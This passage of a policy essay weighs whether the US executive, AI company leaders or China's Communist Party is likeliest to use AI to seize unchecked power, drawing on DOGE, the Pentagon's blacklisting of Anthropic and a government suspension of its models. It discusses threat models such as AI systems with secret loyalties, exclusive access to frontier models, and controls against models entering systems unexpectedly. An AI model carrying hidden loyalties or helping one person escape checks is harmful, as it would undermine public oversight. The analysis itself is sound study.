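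None of these lawyers ranks the US executive against China or company leaders. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that someone could write a version of his argument about China, Russia or North Korea, because every ruler has trouble controlling subordinates. But rulers in those countries have fewer independent officials to get around, so AI could change more in the United States even if a Chinese leader remained more likely to hold unchecked power. That would justify raising the estimate for the US executive, but not necessarily ranking it above anyone else.

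How long a higher estimate should last also depends on why it was raised. A ranker who moved US officials up because of Trump's conduct should expect to reverse part of that change when he leaves office, while one who did so because of *Slaughter* should wait to reverse it until Congress takes back some of the agencies' powers or the Court reverses itself.

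## Did closer ties between technology firms and the government make one actor out of two?

A president can dismiss officials who refuse his orders, but only a few companies can build the AI that would replace them. Those companies drew much closer to the government in 2025, but later events suggest the two remained separate actors, contrary to what some critics of the industry concluded. Trump fell out with Musk in less than five months, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off its best models for about three weeks. The government can clearly punish an AI company or hold up its products, but none of these disputes led a company to provide something it had refused to provide.

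### Why an alliance would matter

The state has soldiers, police and the legal authority to use them, while the companies have the AI systems, the chips to run them and the few people who know how to build better ones. With the president's support, a company leader would not need his own armed force or secret loyalties built into AI systems, because he could deliver obedient systems openly. An alliance would also give the companies a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei put companies last in his list because they lack both.

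Most rankings list the state and the companies separately, which makes an alliance hard to place. Suppose a writer gives China's Communist Party 6%, the US executive acting alone 3%, company leaders acting alone 3%, and the two acting together 4% (all invented figures). Her ranking depends on where she counts the joint 4%, even though her beliefs stay the same. If she adds it to either the executive or company leaders, that actor reaches 7% and comes first. If she splits it evenly, each gets 5% and the Communist Party comes first.

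Technology firms and the government can have close ties and remain separate actors, because partners who want different things can also block each other. The best test of whether they remained separate is what happened when they disagreed, and nearly all the serious disagreements came after the ties formed.

### The ties of 2025

| Date in 2025 | Tie | Size | What each side gained |
|---|---|---|---|
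| 20 January to 30 May | Musk leads DOGE while running his companies | No sum | He gained influence over agencies; Trump gained an ally with money and engineers |
| 21 January | Stargate data centres | $500 billion planned over four years | Companies gained the president's backing; he gained an investment to announce |
| 14 July | Four defence AI contracts | Up to $200 million each | Companies entered military work; the Pentagon gained their best models |
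| August and September | Chatbots for civilian agencies | $1 or less per agency | Companies gained users; agencies gained cheap AI |
| 22 August | Federal stake in Intel | $8.9 billion for about 10% | Intel gained money; the government became a large shareholder |

Musk was the closest link between the technology firms and the government. He had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and then led DOGE as a special government employee, a temporary status that limits work to 130 days a year. He was still running Tesla, xAI and SpaceX, which had large federal contracts. This double role led Stanger to worry that federal data might reach xAI. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, took over the technology service of the General Services Administration. GZERO Media reported that the agency's plans there included an AI coding assistant and the GSAi chatbot.

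Several technology investors also took government posts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and the data company Scale AI, became head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Vice President Vance had been a venture capitalist too. Administrations of both parties recruit from the industries they oversee, so these appointments are stronger evidence of access and shared opinions than of a joint plan.

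The largest sum in the table is private money. OpenAI announced that it would supply Stargate's initial equity with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and that they would start spending $100 billion immediately. Stargate was the president's most prominent technology project in the first week of the administration, and Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help its data centres get electricity. Within a day, Musk, who was Trump's leading technology adviser, wrote that the companies didn't have the money.

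The defence contracts were worth at most $800 million together, less than 0.2% of what Stargate's backers planned to spend. The companies benefited mainly by getting their systems into the armed forces. Access also seems to have mattered more than revenue in the civilian deals. The General Services Administration announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would charge $1, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents per agency. A company has little reason to set such low prices unless it expects agencies to keep using the product, and an agency that has reorganised its work around one chatbot may find it hard to refuse a higher price later.

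With Intel, the government put pressure on the company. On 7 August Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan visited the White House and kept his job, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government a stake. The government paid mostly with grants it had already awarded but not yet paid out. Intel said the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters, so the stake itself gives a president little control. The demand for Tan's resignation gave Trump more, and he could make it without the government owning any shares. Intel makes chips rather than leading AI models, so this is evidence about the government's methods more than about its control of frontier AI.

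### Critics who already blamed the industry

In *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, published by Tech Policy Press on 9 February 2025, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio described the events at DOGE as a coup in progress, happening "cubicle by cubicle" rather than in the streets. In Salvaggio's account, officials first claim that AI can do an agency's work, then dismiss the staff, whose knowledge goes with them. Whoever writes the replacement chatbot's instructions can then turn the agency to any purpose. Eventually the system fails, and the government has to hire the companies that built it, because they have created a "nationwide IT crisis that they alone can fix".

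Schneier and Sanders think AI is dangerous because it could do officials' jobs and obey one person. Salvaggio thinks it can't do those jobs and only has to look like a plausible competitor until the officials are gone, so on his account the coup could succeed with the chatbots of 2025. He thinks the coup would be complete once an automated system had taken over Congress's decisions about spending and engineers were steering the money toward the executive's goals.

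He names Musk, Shedd, Sacks, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the head of the White House budget office, treating politicians and technologists as one group. But his argument allows for either side to gain power over the other. The executive gains if Trump and Musk can set the chatbot's purpose, but if only the companies can repair it, they gain at the executive's expense. A president who depends on a contractor to keep his own government running faces a new check on his power that voters can't control.

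Salvaggio acknowledges that the plan also depends on a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy and a Congress that does nothing. The automation he expected had not arrived by the time DOGE's temporary organisation expired. His claim that cutting staff can weaken an agency, whether or not the software works, has held up better.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) made a broader case four months later in the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*. They describe "tech oligarchs" who use AI to justify rewriting society's foundations, including by breaking up the federal government and taking citizens' data in the name of efficiency. They treat DOGE as an instructive case of a wider pattern, in which officials present AI as the answer to a social problem and use it to cut budgets. They also cite MyCity, a New York City project that they say spent millions of dollars on flawed AI.

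Brennan and colleagues also explain why companies would seek government work. By their figures, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion more than it earned in a year and OpenAI lost $5 billion. They call the AI industry a bubble and say that its companies are using subsidies and public contracts to reduce their risk. If so, the companies need the government more than it needs them, which fits poorly with the idea that oligarchs run the state. The companies' need has probably eased since. Anthropic sold shares on 19 November 2026 in what The Business Times' *Nvidia’s shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* calls the largest initial public offering in history.

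Neither text records a change of mind about who is most dangerous. Brennan and colleagues repeat the institute's 2023 claim that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in the hands of Big Tech, and Salvaggio traces the coup to beliefs already standard in Silicon Valley. Both thought 2025 confirmed their earlier ranking, with the industry at the top and the government now serving it. They may have been right, but they aren't examples of writers who moved US officials up because of DOGE. Their evidence is also mixed. *Artificial Power* welcomes federal antitrust cases against Google and Meta, including a request to break up part of Google's business, which a government that had merged with Big Tech would be unlikely to make.

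### Trump and Musk fall out

On 5 June 2025, six days after Musk left the government, he and Trump quarrelled in public over a tax and spending bill that Musk thought would add too much to the national debt. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's federal subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but he took this back within hours. A month later he announced a new political party.

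Business between Musk's companies and the government went on much as before after his personal alliance with Trump broke down. Each man had threatened to withdraw something the other needed, but neither did. On 14 July, less than six weeks after the quarrel, the Pentagon gave xAI one of its four AI contracts, and the 42-cent deal with civilian agencies followed in September.

Trump and Musk's argument over a budget bill in June 2025 matters because a coup requires a kind of trust that buying software doesn't. People who plan a coup can send each other to prison, so two allies who split over a budget would make poor conspirators. However, a president may prefer a supplier who fears losing his contracts to one who is a friend, and Musk had reason to fear that after the argument.

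### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important dispute was over what military AI should refuse to do. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes Anthropic's account, given in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. In September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

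Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use. He accepted that the armed forces, not private firms, should make operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government had traditionally used for foreign adversaries. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors not to do any business with the company.

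The Pentagon's term "all lawful uses" is broader than it sounds, because under Trump's order of February 2025, a use would count as lawful inside the executive branch if the president thought so, at least until a court disagreed. A contract on those terms would therefore partly settle, in the president's favour, Forethought's question of whether military AI should put the law or the head of state first.

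The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one of the laws and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, but the rest of the government may use it.

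Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

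Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

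Katsas's concern is serious for people who fear company leaders more than presidents. An unelected supplier that decides what an army's AI will refuse to do could one day paralyse the army. The best answer is that Anthropic told the Pentagon about its restrictions, whereas secret loyalties are dangerous because the customer doesn't know about them. A customer who knows can buy from somebody else, and the Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

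That answer also limits what Anthropic's refusal achieved, because the president lost access to Claude but could still use other AI. The company says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other companies will have noticed that loss, even if the full court eventually removes the label.

### Three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations, while Fable 5, much the same model with stronger safeguards, had just gone on sale to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around its safeguards.

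The directive's legal basis was export control, which the Commerce Department administers. US export rules can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, though the directive didn't order a general shutdown. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the government's use of export controls on leading AI models.

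The government later lifted the restrictions, ending a "weekslong dispute" (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions on some of its most powerful*). Fable was on sale again by 4 July, so the public was without it for at most 22 days. Anthropic had given the administration written assurances about its future procedures, but neither side had published them by then.

In June 2026 the companies and the state were not a single actor, and the companies themselves were not united against the order. Masnick (2026), a technology journalist, reports that the tip about the safeguards came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, though Amazon may simply have found a real danger and reported it. He adds that venture capitalists who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump did so.

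The journalist Robert Wright drew the most direct connection to power concentration in his newsletter, Nonzero, on 4 July. He argued that while the order was in force, the administration had access to Mythos and the public had neither model. A president with this authority could keep the best AI for himself, use it for repression, and deny it to anyone who might resist him. Wright suggested that Mythos could run persuasive social media accounts that evade detection, or search public data about the president's enemies for patterns that a weaker model would miss. He found no evidence that Trump had done either, although there were reports that the government had used Mythos in cyber operations against other countries.

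Wright thought the order might well have been right, because Fable could help someone design a new pathogen if they got past its safeguards. But he objected that the president had acted with little explanation and on an unclear legal foundation, and he wanted Congress to design the limits on this power. He was more worried after OpenAI accepted a government delay of its next model, GPT-5.6, without protest. Nonzero quotes the newsletter Transformer, which described this as the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for the most capable AI.

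Forethought calls the danger Wright describes "exclusive access", but in June 2026 access was not quite exclusive. Anthropic had built the models and presumably still had them, as did any of its American staff who needed them. That left at least two holders, Anthropic and the government, and they were in a legal fight with each other. If they had been close allies, few outsiders would have had an equally good model to help them discover what the two were doing. Wright's argument is strongest when the company and the president are on the same side. The danger also grows if a hold-up lasts a year rather than three weeks, because rivals need time to catch up and a president needs time to use a lead.

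### The accord and Nvidia

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Pentagon's victory over Anthropic, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

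At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year. They aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the controls should stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These milestones address AI that disobeys its operators, but not AI that obeys the wrong person, and they don't limit what the government may ask a company to build. A good auditor might still find a secret loyalty in a model while looking for other faults.

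InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company's retreat from a voluntary promise would be enough to endanger the public. He wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and to let the authorities block the training or release of a model under set conditions. Such a law would provide the legal foundation that Wright found missing. But the president might still control that power, because after *Slaughter* Congress may be unable to create a regulator that he can't control.

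Sacks, who has since left his White House post, objects for a different reason. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, and in August 2026 he called Amodei's approach a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) takes his side and explains the worry that expensive rules would keep new firms out. On this view, the government and the largest companies could still become one actor, but through regulation that the companies asked for.

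Trump's influence over a company was most visible in November. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, left his post amid reports about his private life, one of which raised security concerns. On 22 November Trump publicly called for his return. The next day, after hearing from senior government officials, the board unanimously reinstated him (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that officials had spent the weekend planning his return and had given the company assurances.

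Trump told a television interviewer that he had convinced the board. Mediafax's *Trump a câștigat până la 15 milioane de dolari din acțiunile Nvidia* relays a report that he may have held up to 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September, so he may also have profited from the decision. But the board had its own reasons, since shareholders and thousands of employees wanted Huang back. The shares rose by 31.5% that day. The episode is stronger evidence that a president can help choose who runs the leading AI chip company than that he can impose someone the company doesn't want.

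### Merger, dominance or mutual check

The idea that the two merged fits the first months of 2025 best, when one man led a government project and an AI company at once. Since then, the government has punished some companies and helped others, and the companies have competed, informed on each other and disagreed about regulation. Conflict is easier to see in public evidence than cooperation, because lawsuits and angry posts make the news, while a quiet agreement between a president and a chief executive would leave little to report. The disputes rule out a merger of the government with the whole industry, but not a close partnership with one firm.

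State dominance describes 2026 better. Anthropic shut off its models within hours of receiving a letter that gave no reasons, and OpenAI accepted a delay without contesting it. But this was mostly power to stop things. After a year of pressure the Pentagon still didn't have an unrestricted Claude, and Hegseth responded by giving up Claude altogether. A president who wants a loyal AI workforce needs somebody to build it, and threats are less useful for that than for keeping a product off the market. Officials also didn't always take the same position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the Fable order, said on 2 September that Anthropic was "back on the right side", according to Curi's *Lutnick* (2026), while government lawyers were still defending the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company.

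The companies do check the president to some extent, as Anthropic's refusal and Lin's ruling show, but a president could get around that check without merging with the industry or dominating it, because he needs only one company with a good enough model and a willing leader. Suppose that four companies could each supply what a president wanted for an illegitimate purpose, and that each would independently refuse with a probability of 70%. The chance that all four would refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the treatment of Anthropic made each company more afraid, and the probability of refusal fell to 50%, the chance would drop to about 6%. These figures are invented, and real companies watch one another, so one refusal might encourage the rest.

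## Why did other writers keep China first or name a different domestic threat?

Writers who still put the Chinese Communist Party first after 2025 mainly pointed out that it already rules without elections, uses AI for repression, and has the only AI laboratories that come close to matching America's. People in and around the Trump administration focused on domestic threats, and worried about career officials, regulators, a few AI companies and politically slanted models. Neither group wrote much about whether the president could use AI to escape the checks on him. Yet David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave one of the starkest warnings of 2026 about what a US government could do with AI.

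### The case for China

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, calls a Chinese lead in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" to very powerful systems. Its strongest evidence concerns the Chinese Communist Party's motives. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition with biometric records to watch more people than human officers could alone. The party also uses AI to censor speech and break into foreign companies and government agencies, and it exports surveillance technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent. The party already uses AI for repression, whereas people who fear an American president or chief executive have to infer what he might do with tools he doesn't yet have.

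The Chinese Communist Party is an odd case of AI-enabled power concentration because it held unchecked power long before AI was useful and has few checks left to remove. AI could make that power permanent, or move it from the party to one man.

Anthropic's evidence about China's means is more mixed. China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier, but Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories keep up by smuggling American chips, renting data centres abroad, and training their models on answers collected from rival models through fake accounts ("distillation"). It thinks the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped these practices.

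These figures support Anthropic's policy better than they support ranking China first. They suggest that the party is ahead of American actors on motive and opportunity but behind them on means, and that it could fall further behind. They also point to a problem that Anthropic doesn't discuss. In its hopeful scenario, a small number of American companies have models that China can't match for a year or two, which is the "exclusive access" Forethought warns about. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the party would have been the first to have a system that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, but it doesn't consider what an American president might do with first access.

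The argument also assumes that democracies will keep their checks on power. Anthropic says that elected governments should be responsible for AI, but doesn't examine whether those governments will stay within their limits. The paper comes closest when it lists "resilience", or political stability during economic change, as one of four areas of competition, but then sets that subject aside. It doesn't mention DOGE or the president's claims of wider power. It describes the Trump administration as a partner that has championed export controls and the sale of American AI abroad.

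When Anthropic published this, it was fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting and wanted the government to tighten controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. It therefore had good reason to be polite to the government, so its omission of the events of 2025 is weak evidence that its staff thought them unimportant.

Some national security writers are less concerned with China's political system than with any state that tries to monopolise superintelligence. They propose deterrence modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that bid aggressively for sole control would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that great powers already face this threat.

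This approach treats the United States as one of the countries that may need deterring. But it treats each country as a single actor, so it offers little protection against a president who uses AI against his own population. China, which might sabotage an American project that threatened it, would have much less reason to sabotage one that threatened only Congress.

### What the critics dispute

Two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven of Anthropic's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He agrees that AI surveillance is worrying, but he thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression becoming entrenched worldwide. He compares that reasoning to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy. He also cites two scholars of internet governance,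 Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet technology makes governments more repressive unless they have already chosen authoritarianism. If Ding is right, a Chinese lead would do most of its political harm in China and in countries that are already autocracies.

Ding also thinks AI will change national power slowly. Anthropic expects an army to put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years", but Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that such changes took much longer. Electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He adds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so having good models wouldn't guarantee that China used them widely.

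Ding concedes that AI that improves itself could break the pattern. In reply, he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after it. One of his readers complained that he still wasn't taking the prospect of very fast progress seriously. The complaint is fair, since a few months of cleanup at one company are weak evidence about systems several generations later. Xinjiang also suggests that a police force can adopt a technology before the rest of the economy does.

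Ding's history affects the estimates for several actors. If AI spreads slowly, it will spread slowly through US agencies too, which lowers the estimate for every government. Goldsmith expected roughly this when he doubted that Washington could soon build a model of the president's wishes. Ding's evidence that China adopts technology more slowly than the United States also changes the order, moving the US executive up relative to the party.

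Other critics of Amodei object that a government can be autocratic toward its own people without being aggressive toward other countries. They add that treating China as an enemy may make it one, because each country will see the other's defences as preparations for an attack. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of the essay that contains Amodei's list. He thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He still supports Amodei's main policy of keeping advanced chips from China, though he doubts Amodei's reasoning for it.

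The distinction between repression and aggression is sound, but it weakens the case for ranking China first less than it appears to. China has about 1.4 billion people, and a government with permanent, unchecked power over them would be one of the largest concentrations of power in history even if it never threatened a neighbour. Amodei says that the Chinese would be the most likely victims. A writer who values their freedom as much as anyone else's can rank the party first without believing that it wants to conquer other countries. The distinction is a much stronger objection to using that ranking to justify an arms race, since an American lead wouldn't obviously free anyone in China.

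Another objection is that Amodei treats American AI leadership as safe when American institutions look increasingly fragile, especially to Europeans. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that advanced AI weakens democracy by default because governments will no longer need their people, and that good courts and a free press today wouldn't prevent this.

Amodei's answer is a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", which he says should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He finds autonomous weapons and AI for military strategy harder to judge, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which lost it a great deal of business, suggests he meant at least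 part of this.

The Pentagon dispute also supports a better argument for keeping China first, though Anthropic couldn't easily make it in May 2026. The ranking requires only that American institutions be stronger than China's. An American company refused a demand from its own defence department, sued the government and won one of its two cases. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company suing the People's Liberation Army over its terms of use. A writer can believe that US checks weakened badly in 2025 and still think they are much stronger than China's.

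But this compares opportunity at one moment, and it doesn't cancel the American advantage in means. A writer who still put China first in 2026 may also have greatly raised their estimate for the US executive.

### The defence of DOGE and presidential control

Supporters of the administration believe that unelected officials already had too much power. In the Oval Office on 11 February 2025, Elon Musk called the federal bureaucracy an unelected fourth branch of government and asked what democracy meant if bureaucrats were in charge. Trump's order of 18 February, which brought independent agencies under White House supervision, was based on the same idea, that officials with great executive power must answer to the elected president. Trump had promised an efficiency commission under Musk two months before the election, so his supporters could say that voters had known about the plan and approved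 it.

On this account, DOGE spread power more fairly by returning it to voters. The complaint has some force, because career officials make decisions that affect millions of people, and voters who dislike those decisions often have no one to vote out. Chief Justice Roberts later relied on similar reasoning when the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss the FTC's commissioners.

The civil service is poorly placed to seize power, though, because its nearly three million employees have no common leader or aim. They can delay a president and sometimes defeat him, but they can't rule in his place. The argument also requires that the president answer to voters and that the people who act in his name answer to him. Musk was unelected too, but the president could tell him to stop. But even the Social Security Administration, by its own account, didn't know about the voter data agreement that a DOGE staff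 member signed. Someone who believes in presidential accountability should find that case as troubling as DOGE's opponents do.

DOGE's supporters also argue that the government can't find fraud without combining its records. The title of Trump's March 2025 order on information silos refers to stopping waste, fraud and abuse. In 2024 the GAO estimated that fraud cost the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. An agency can much more easily catch someone claiming benefits in a dead relative's name if it can see death records. In a five-month test before Trump took office, the Treasury used a wider set of Social Security's death records to prevent or recover more than $31 million in bad payments.

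That test supports data sharing, but not necessarily the way DOGE did it. The Treasury used specific records for a specific purpose, with permission from Congress. A 1988 law gave agencies a procedure for matching records by computer, including written agreements and a chance for people to contest errors before losing benefits. The procedure is slow, and a new administration could reasonably want to speed it up. Fighting fraud is a much weaker reason to give people administrator access to personnel systems in case a later project needs it, as OPM did.

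DOGE also misread some of what it found. Musk suggested in February 2025 that large numbers of people well over 100 were fraudulently collecting Social Security. He was right that the records were bad, but the agency's inspector general had already looked into the problem in 2023. About 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier had no recorded date of death, and almost none of them were receiving payments.

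The administration argues that DOGE team members met the Privacy Act's requirements because they were executive branch staff who needed the records for work the president had ordered. That argument failed in the OPM case and is unsettled elsewhere. This dispute is narrower than the one about accountability, because even if a court found every search lawful, a critic could still object that the law lets a president have too much information about his opponents.

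State-capacity reformers, who want to rebuild the government's ability to get things done, shared much of DOGE's diagnosis. Jennifer Pahlka helped set up the US Digital Service, which Trump turned into DOGE. In her 2023 book *Recoding America*, she blamed layers of procedure for the failure of public services and argued that agencies put following the rules ahead of serving the public. These reformers want more technologists inside government, so DOGE's execution disappointed them. The Brookings report on federal AI shows that the cuts removed AI specialists the government had only just hired.

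These writers' criticism is partly at odds with the argument about power. A more competent state could detect fraud and pay benefits on time, but it would also be more useful to a president who wanted to abuse it.

### Regulators, AI companies and slanted models

On the day Musk spoke in the Oval Office, Vice President JD Vance described the administration's concerns about AI at a summit in Paris. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). California Insider reports that he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that rules would mainly benefit established developers. Fox News (2025) quotes him as promising that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

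Vance also named foreign governments as a threat. In a clip in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accuses hostile powers of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and promises to block them. So the foreign threat he names is close to the one Anthropic names. The domestic threats he names are regulators and the large companies that benefit from their rules.

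David Sacks argued in August 2025 that several firms with good models were keeping each other in check, which avoided what he called the "Orwellian" outcome of one model or faction ruling everyone (Fortune, 2025). He also favoured open-source models, which he said offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. This is a serious reply to people who rank company leaders high among the threats, because a chief executive can't easily overpower everyone else if his rivals and customers have systems nearly as good as his. But it depends on the leading company's advantage staying small, and automated AI research could widen it.

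Sacks thought regulation could destroy this balance. In a16z's podcast *David Sacks* (2025), the hosts describe a "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies were promoting, much the same charge Sacks had made against Anthropic. Economists have found that large firms in other industries benefit from costly rules, and a company can believe its own warnings and still profit from the rules.

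Sacks had less evidence for a coordinated movement behind the warnings. He presented effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much research on AI risk, as a single coordinated campaign for regulation. Fortune (2025) points out that even a critic's map of the field includes hundreds of separate organisations, and that some want pauses in AI development while others pay for technical research at AI companies. Their similar language shows that they read each other's work, but it doesn't show that anyone directs them.

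The administration acted on this view of regulators. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order in December 2025 weakened the states' power to set their own rules for AI, arguing that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order looks like a safeguard if regulators are ranked as the greater danger, because 50 sets of state rules are 50 opportunities for capture. It looks like a warning if the president is ranked higher, because the states are among the few regulators he can't dismiss, and they have become more valuable since the Supreme Court made it doubtful that Congress can create an independent federal regulator.

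The administration treated slanted AI as a threat in a separate order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. The order describes a real problem, since a few companies decide how their models answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people, and Davidson had already pointed to Musk's use of Grok.

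The order restricts only what the government buys, and vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions they give a model. But someone in the executive branch has to decide which answers are neutral. A company that wants federal contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone, because maintaining two versions is expensive. The order could reduce a company's influence over what citizens read while increasing the president's.

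### Sacks on a government AI

By June 2026 Sacks had left the White House, and he described a threat much closer to the one that worried the administration's critics. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, partly to share their profits and partly to block decisions that might harm the public. Sacks replied that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. He predicted that a central government AI would "curate reality", monitor Americans on a large scale, and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He warned that the United States could beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

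Sacks had conservatives in mind as the victims, so he was presumably imagining a future president of the left. But the mechanism he describes could work under a president of any party, as long as the government controls powerful AI and is willing to use it on citizens. Schneier, Rozenshtein and Forethought fear the same thing. Anyone who accepts Sacks's argument has a reason to put the US executive on a list of possible power grabbers, although he didn't draw up such a list or say where the executive would rank.

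Within hours, Trump took a different view from Sacks, saying he had talked to the companies about a partnership in which the public would share in their success. Ma relays a report that officials had discussed having firms hand over shares voluntarily, with the returns possibly going to American households as dividends. According to the report, Sam Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. Paying dividends to households would not give the government control of the firms, and its stake in Intel came with few votes. Sacks also put too much emphasis on ownership. A week after his warning, the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to shut off its best models, even though the government owned no shares in the company.

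### Which disagreements are about facts

Better information would narrow some of these disputes, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because they concern who is entitled to power.

| Question | Mainly about | Why people answer differently |
|---|---|---|
| How close is China to the frontier, and how fast would it put AI to use? | Facts | Anthropic looks at models and chips, Ding at how long earlier technologies took to spread |
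| Would a Chinese lead spread repression abroad? | Facts | Exports of surveillance tools are real, but their effect on other governments is uncertain |
| Did DOGE need such broad access to find fraud? | Facts | Estimated losses are large, but narrower access has also caught bad payments |
| Are companies using safety rules to keep out rivals? | Facts | A sincere warning and a self-interested one can lead to the same rule |
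| Is an official who resists the president a check or an obstacle? | Legitimacy | Some trust elections most, others want power divided between elections as well |
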